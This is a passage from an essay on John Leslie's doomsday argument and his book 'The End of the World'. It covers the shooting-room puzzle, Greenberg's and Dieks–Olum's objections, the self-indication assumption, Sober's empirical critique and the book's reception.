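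They also show that equal chances are possible if we allow infinitely small probabilities. Tracy's 90 per cent and George's 1 in 36 are then both correct, but only because being called in gives George reason to doubt that the game will ever end. His probability that it will end drops from 100 per cent to 5 in 162, or about 3 per cent, and 90 per cent of 5 in 162 is 1 in 36. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* traces the puzzle to the infinite expected number of players and offers little hope of a straightforward solution.

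Neither of Bartha and Hitchcock's answers depends on determinism, and they reject Leslie's appeal to it. Deterministic dice might be determined never to show a double six, so George cannot conclude from determinism alone that the game will end. They mention one version that their proof does not cover, in which the executioner has thrown the dice in advance, knows how long the game will last, and rigs the numbers so that George is certain to be called at some point. George would then be much more like a name in an urn, and 90 per cent would be a reasonable figure if he was equally likely to be anyone in the game. This requires someone to settle the size of the group first and then give George a random place in it. Determinism would settle the size of the human race without giving you a random place in it.

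Robin Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, called Leslie's appeal to non-determinism "sloppy thinking", though he thought the doomsday argument might still have some force because we don't know how large the risks are. We can be ignorant of the size of a risk whether or not the world is deterministic. Hanson imagined being unsure whether the Shooting Room game ends on a double six or on any double. Being called into the room favours the double-six rule, because that game lasts longer and calls more people. He suspected that seeing how many people were in the room could instead favour the any-double rule, as Leslie would expect.

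Bostrom also disagreed with Leslie, but he defended the argument's logic more than Hanson did. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998), he summarised Leslie's view as giving the argument full force under determinism, none under radical indeterminism, and a compromise in between. He was "highly unconvinced" and could not see how the compromise could be coherent. He rejected the claim again in a footnote to *The Doomsday Argument*, without giving a reason. His self-sampling assumption suggests one, since it depends on how many observers there would be on each hypothesis and makes no exception for hypotheses about chance events.

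But that has a strange result in the shooting room. Suppose you can see that you are alone, so you know this is the first round. If you are a random member of everyone who will ever be called, you are far more likely to be the first person in a short game than in a long one. Weighting every possible length in this way gives a 91 per cent chance that the dice, which the executioner has not yet thrown, will show a double six. This is very hard to believe of fair dice, and Leslie's exception for indeterministic cases avoids it. But it is just as hard to believe if the laws of physics determine how the dice will fall. Leslie has noticed a real problem with treating yourself as a random member of a group whose size depends on what happens next, though he seems wrong to attribute it to indeterminism.

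### How large is the discount?

Leslie did not publish a calculation that leads from 5 per cent to 30. Hanson reports that Leslie thought indeterminism could not be modelled with Bayesian reasoning, and gave this as his reason for offering no exact figures. The figures in the last column below are therefore calculated from his estimates and are not his own.

| Estimate | Risk before | Risk after | Odds of doom multiplied by |
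|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie's essay, February 1996 | 5% | 40% | about 13 |
| The book, as Leslie explained it to Smith | 5% | 30% | about 8 |
| Totals differing a thousandfold, with no discount | 5% | 98% | 1,000 |

If the rival totals differ a thousandfold, Leslie has cut the multiplier by a factor of more than 100. Indeterminism need not account for the whole cut, because a smaller difference between the totals would also lower the multiplier. For example, at today's rate of about 150 million births a year, humanity would reach about 135 billion births in five centuries and eight times that in about seven thousand years. If those were the only two possibilities, the full argument would raise a 5 per cent risk to about 30 per cent without any discount.

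Another way to reach a 30 per cent risk is to average two estimates. If the risk is 98 per cent when the future is determined and 5 per cent when it is open, giving determinism a probability of about 27 per cent produces an overall risk of 30 per cent. This procedure is clear, but it treats the world as either wholly determined or wholly open, whereas Leslie told Smith that it might be indeterministic to a significant *extent*. Without a rule for turning that extent into a multiplier, 30 per cent is a judgement about how far to trust the argument.

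### What Leslie kept

The 1997 article mostly discusses a different puzzle. If chance divides people into a large group and a small one, each person has good reason to believe they are in the large group, but knows that everyone in the other group has equally good reason to believe the same. Leslie concluded that justified belief can depend on who holds it, and he used this to answer a new objection to the doomsday argument. Bostrom summarises his reply in his annotated *Preprint archive*, saying that Leslie's example was fallacious and rested on an ambiguity between sense and reference.

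In the same article Leslie says that even if the world is indeterministic, the argument can still give us reason not to believe that a long future for humanity "is as good as determined". Someone who is nearly certain that our descendants will fill the galaxy treats the total number of humans as almost settled, like the number of balls in an urn, so the argument applies to them with almost full force. Someone who already thinks the future could go either way has much less to revise. Most people who take Leslie's catalogue of dangers seriously would accept this modest conclusion without any argument about birth rank.

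Leslie later used indeterminism to defend the hope of an endless afterlife. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) considers whether reasoning similar to the doomsday argument rules out such an afterlife, since anyone with infinitely many experiences to come would be extraordinarily early in the series. He replies that this reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world, and that it may fail anyway when the series is infinite. Bostrom had raised the same difficulty about an infinite number of humans, each of whom would be "infinitely early".

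Two years later Leslie was less hopeful. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) admits that how to apply the principle behind the argument is controversial, but thinks we can safely conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". He also says that humans will probably start to spread across the galaxy if they survive a little longer. Unless such a spread would usually fail once begun, the chance of surviving even that long cannot be high either. This is hard to reconcile with a 70 per cent chance of surviving five centuries.

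## How was the book received, and do its critics refute the argument?

Reviewers mostly thought better of the book than of the doomsday argument. Antony Flew, who reviewed it in *Philosophy* in 1997, was an exception. He noted that the argument had met so many fierce challenges that Leslie spent most of two chapters defending it. Flew himself called it "manifestly valid", a phrase Smith quotes, and said no more about it.

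Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, a critical notice in the journal *Inquiry*, agreed with the book's main point but found the doomsday argument unconvincing. He also complained that Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Leslie is open to this complaint because he criticised Rawls for giving no reason to prefer large populations to small ones. Anyone who thinks that extra worthwhile lives always add value must explain how to avoid the repugnant conclusion. But Leslie could think extinction a terrible loss without believing that more people are always better.

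Smith's critical notice appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 1998. Leslie answered one of its criticisms by citing a press report of forecasts, which proved incorrect, that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash at the millennium and paralyse whole societies. Kent Peacock of the University of Lethbridge reviewed the book for the Canadian journal *Dialogue* in 1999.

Bracewell, in his 1996 review for Times Higher Education, objected that no observation could ever refute the anthropic principle, so it did not deserve the status of a scientific hypothesis. He is right that it cannot be refuted, but this weakens the argument less than he supposed. Carter's principle is close to a truism about how to interpret evidence, and no observation could refute Bayes' theorem either. The further step of treating oneself as a random human does need defending, but Bracewell did not discuss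 it separately.

Two reviewers found the book hard to read. John Allemang, in the Canadian trade magazine *Quill and Quire* in May 1996, called it difficult and largely esoteric, and thought the doomsday argument took up too much of it, though he found the arguments "always challenging". Reilly, in *The Long View*, called it "a bit of a mess" that listed disasters with little regard for order or plausibility. He thought the ethics was by far the best part, and said he had never seen a more intriguing argument against Hume's moral theory.

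### Greenberg's two conditions

Mark Greenberg made the most thorough attack on the argument in the London Review of Books in 1999. He starts with an urn that holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls. You draw ball 3, which is ten times as likely if there are only 10. Greenberg accepts that this favours the smaller number, but he denies that it has anything to do with 3 being unusually "early" among 100. Suppose an urn holds either 20 or 40 names and yours comes out 20th. That is in the middle of 40 and last out of 20, yet it doubles the odds that there were only 20. Leslie's distinction between "typical" and "exceptional" positions is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

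The inference from ball 3 also depends on two conditions. The first is that every ball in the urn has an equal chance of being drawn. If balls 11 to 100 are heavier and sink out of reach, ball 3 is as likely to come out of the full urn as out of the small one, so drawing it is no evidence of which urn it came from.

The other condition is that the ball you drew would certainly have been in the urn if there were only 10. Suppose instead that the 10 could be any 10 of the 100. Ball 3 then has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the small urn, and a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn if it is there. Its overall chance of being drawn is 1 in 100, the same as from the full urn, so again there is no shift.

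Greenberg argues that no human being can meet both conditions. Suppose first that you could have had any birth rank. If Doom Delayed is true, you are one of perhaps trillions of people. Under Doom Soon only about 100 billion people would ever have existed, and you might not have been one of them. Now suppose that the first 100 billion people would have been the same individuals however long humanity lasted. You would then certainly have existed under Doom Soon, but you could not have been one of the later people, so you are not a random member of all the people who ever live. Either way, you are no more likely to be alive now under Doom Soon than under Doom Delayed.

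A difficulty with this is that the numbers in Greenberg's altered urn are names, while a birth rank is a position. Ball 3 may be missing from the urn, but any human race of at least 60 billion people has a 60 billionth member. If somebody lined up the balls in the urn and renumbered them from 1, the ball you drew would be ten times as likely to be third in line if there were 10 balls as if there were 100, and the probability shift toward 10 balls would return. Greenberg's objection therefore requires the evidence to be that you in particular exist and have this rank, and it fails if the evidence is only that someone picked from the actual human race has this rank.

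Leslie wanted the narrower evidence, holding that only the chance of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human, matters. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, he insisted that we need consider only the actual course of history, in which you definitely exist. Greenberg answers that Bayes' theorem makes us compare different possible histories, which we cannot do by looking only at the actual one. But Leslie can compare them by asking what share of the people in each would have your rank, even though he refuses to ask how likely you were to be one of those people.

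Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, replied that Greenberg confuses chances with degrees of belief. Bostrom needs to assume only that someone who had forgotten their birth rank, as in the isolation chamber, should give every rank the same probability. He doesn't need to assume that you might have been born in another century. Greenberg can still object that we know our birth ranks.

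Bostrom deals more easily with Greenberg's claim that both hypotheses start from the present, since humanity has not ended yet, so whoever considers the argument will always stand at the starting point of both. This is true of phrases like "doom soon", whose meaning changes with the speaker, but not of "200 billion people in all", which means the same whether a Roman or a modern reader says it. Bostrom thought Greenberg's condition about existing in the smaller pool "somewhat more substantial", because it leads to the main rival to Leslie's reasoning.

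### Is your existence evidence for a long future?

Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, had already raised the underlying objection in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992. If humanity has a long future, more people will ever live, so you were more likely to exist at all. The self-indication assumption therefore treats your existence as evidence for Doom Delayed. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with first showing, in 1994, that this exactly cancels the argument's shift in probability toward early doom.

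Ken Olum developed the objection in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. With Bostrom's totals and a 5 per cent prior for the smaller one, it works like this:

| Evidence taken into account | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers only | 5% | 95% |
| Dangers and your existence | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| Dangers, your existence and your birth rank | 5% | 95% |

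You could be any of 1,000 times as many people if the larger total is correct, so the 5 to 95 odds on the smaller total become 5 to 95,000. But your particular rank is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total, which changes the odds to 5,000 to 95,000, or 5 to 95 again. Your position in history therefore gives you no reason to change the estimate you got from studying plagues and bombs.

Leslie replied that merely possible people do not find themselves anywhere. Bostrom explains this reply with a case in which God tosses a fair coin once, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Nobody else exists, and you know that you were created this way. On the self-indication assumption, you should be about 91 per cent confident that the coin landed heads. Leslie says 50 per cent, because if it landed tails, the other nine people never exist, and you could not have found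 yourself among them.

If the people are numbered and you learn that you are number 1, Leslie's probability for tails rises from 50 to 91 per cent, as the probability that there were ten people did in the numbered cubicles example. For someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, the probability of tails rises from 9 to 50 per cent, the ordinary probability for a fair coin.

Olum compares two experiments whose interpretation nobody disputes. In one, the experimenter tosses a coin and summons either ten or a thousand people at random from a large pool. Being summoned is strong evidence that she summoned a thousand. In the other, she has promised to include you however the coin lands, so being summoned is no evidence of how many she summoned. Leslie has to treat God's coin toss like the second experiment. But at most ten people could have been promised a place under both outcomes. If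 there are a thousand people, the other 990 are in exactly your situation and would be wrong to reason as if they had been promised a place.

This is a strong argument if creating people is like summoning them from a pool. Leslie denies that there is any pool. In his 1992 answer to Dieks, which Hanson quotes in a mailing-list post, he wrote that things which observe nothing "must be left out of any calculations" about what observers should expect. Hanson disagreed, arguing that our existence has no special importance in the universe and that our description of the possibilities shouldn't presuppose it. Both positions are internally consistent, so the choice between them has to depend largely on their other implications.

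### What each side must accept

Leslie must treat a single toss differently from many. If God tosses the coin a thousand times, about 5,000 people will come from heads and 500 from tails, and Leslie agrees that you should then be about 91 per cent confident that your own toss landed heads. For one toss he stays at 50 per cent, and in the book he therefore accepts that we must not always set probabilities by asking which bets would win over many repetitions. Bostrom thinks repetition is irrelevant, because one toss is enough to favour heads if a thousand other people exist whatever happens. Your chance of being someone the coin created is then about 1 in 100 if it landed heads and made ten people, and about 1 in 1,000 if it landed tails and made one, so learning that the coin created you favours heads by about ten to one.

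By the same reasoning, the doomsday shift would disappear if we knew that the universe contained equal numbers of short-lived and long-lived civilisations. Olum finds it absurd that our prospects should depend on aliens too distant ever to affect us. Bostrom answers that the aliens affect only what we should believe about our prospects, as evidence about distant things often does. The argument is unaffected if we only suspect that aliens exist and don't know how long their civilisations last.

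A worse consequence involves a supernova. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would do great damage but not kill everyone. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space if the star explodes and to stay on Earth otherwise. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, Leslie's reasoning changes the odds of an explosion from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1 per cent. The plan seems to protect us from the star, even if the star has already exploded and its light has yet to arrive. Bostrom, who devised the case, argued that this is less paradoxical than it looks. Olum thought it simpler to reject the reasoning behind it.

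The self-indication assumption has an equally awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two remaining theories, which are equally well supported, though one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. If one theory implies infinitely many observers and the other doesn't, the philosopher can be certain of the infinite one without any experiment.

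Olum mostly accepts this, though he suggests that theories proposing larger universes might deserve lower prior probabilities. Few cosmologists would want to settle the size of the universe this way.

In the book, Leslie's own counterexample to the self-indication assumption comes from astronomy. Marochnik proposed that planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, where stars go round at the same rate as the spiral arms. Suppose that a rival theory puts planets everywhere and gives a hundred times as many observers, that the two theories start out equally plausible, and that we then discover that the Sun lies in the narrow zone. Leslie thinks this surely supports Marochnik's theory. But the self-indication assumption had already made that theory a hundred times less probable than its rival, so the discovery only makes the two equally probable again. Olum replies that the discovery does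 support the theory, by a factor of a hundred, but that the theory started out very improbable. He admits that the result is counterintuitive.

Dieks and Olum's objection shows how one can consistently reject the doomsday shift, but it does not refute Leslie, because he can consistently reject its premise, the self-indication assumption. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects this assumption has to accept the doomsday argument. Bostrom thought the choice of reference class offered another way to avoid the argument. The assumption is still controversial, as *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) notes in passing.

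### Can anyone test the sampling assumption?

In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober revived Bracewell's concern about testing in a sharper form. He thought the assumption behind Leslie's argument could be tested and that it failed the test.

Sober first objects that an urn is a good model only where some chance process is at work. Leslie had answered a similar objection in the book with the example of two drivers, Jim and Mike, who drive equally often in the same city. Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike none, and we can use an urn model to work out whether the difference is likely to be luck, although nobody drew the accidents from an urn. Sober replies that Jim and Mike each have a tendency to crash, whereas nothing has a tendency to assign people their dates of birth.

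But people often use equal probabilities without believing in a random mechanism. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives the example of a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant can sensibly give each door a probability of one third without supposing that anyone chose the door at random. The contestant's ignorance of where the prize is justifies the equal probabilities, though again, we do know our birth rank.

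Ideally, Sober would have tested this by belonging to many species in turn and checking whether those he joined earlier died out sooner. Since he could not, he considered organisations instead. He had joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, then an orchestra, a sailing club, and eventually the American Philosophical Association. Sober argues that if all of them were founded at the same time and still exist, Leslie's assumption implies that those he joined earliest should tend to close first. He collected no data because he thought it obvious that there is no such tendency.

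He is probably right about organisations, but they are not a fair test of Leslie's argument. Suppose that 100 clubs close after enrolling 10 members and another 100 close after enrolling 1,000. Every club has exactly one member who joined third, so that person is as likely to be in a small club as in a large one, and a low membership number is not evidence that the club is small. Leslie can agree, because all these clubs actually exist, as the people in God's thousand tosses do. He disagrees with Dieks about what to believe when there is only one human race, and membership records cannot settle that.

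### The book's later influence

The publisher described *The End of the World* as the first comprehensive survey of its subject. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is a history of research on existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It identifies Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) as the first non-fiction book on such possible catastrophes, and dates the field's emergence to the early 2000s, a few years after Leslie's book was published.

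The researchers who built the field used Leslie's estimate. In a 2006 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom cites Leslie as putting the risk of extinction over the next five hundred years at more than 30 per cent. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gives our present civilisation a 50 per cent chance of surviving the twenty-first century, and says that he himself thinks it would be a mistake to put the risk below 25 per cent. These figures do not measure the same thing, since a civilisation can collapse without the species dying out. Bostrom does not mention that Leslie's figure includes the doomsday shift, without which it would be 5 per cent. He warns that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it, but says that even a 5 per cent risk would be worth taking seriously.

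Mogensen adapts the argument by replacing birth rank with importance. Before looking at the evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we are among the most important people who will ever live. But people alive now may be among them if humanity has an enormous future that depends on what happens in our time. Mogensen argues that, given some plausible assumptions about our own time, this should make us more confident that humanity will die out within a few hundred years.

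In October 2026 Brewer and colleagues defended the doomsday shift, citing Gott and Bostrom for the argument and not Leslie. They multiply two probabilities. The first is the probability that a person with all your characteristics, including your birth rank, exists. This is the same for every total population large enough to include your rank, because only one person can have that rank. The second is the probability that someone picked at random from all humans would be you, which is one divided by the total. They call the resulting preference for smaller totals mild, although it favors 200 billion over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000. The statistician Radford Neal, whose method they modify, uses only the first probability and gets no shift.
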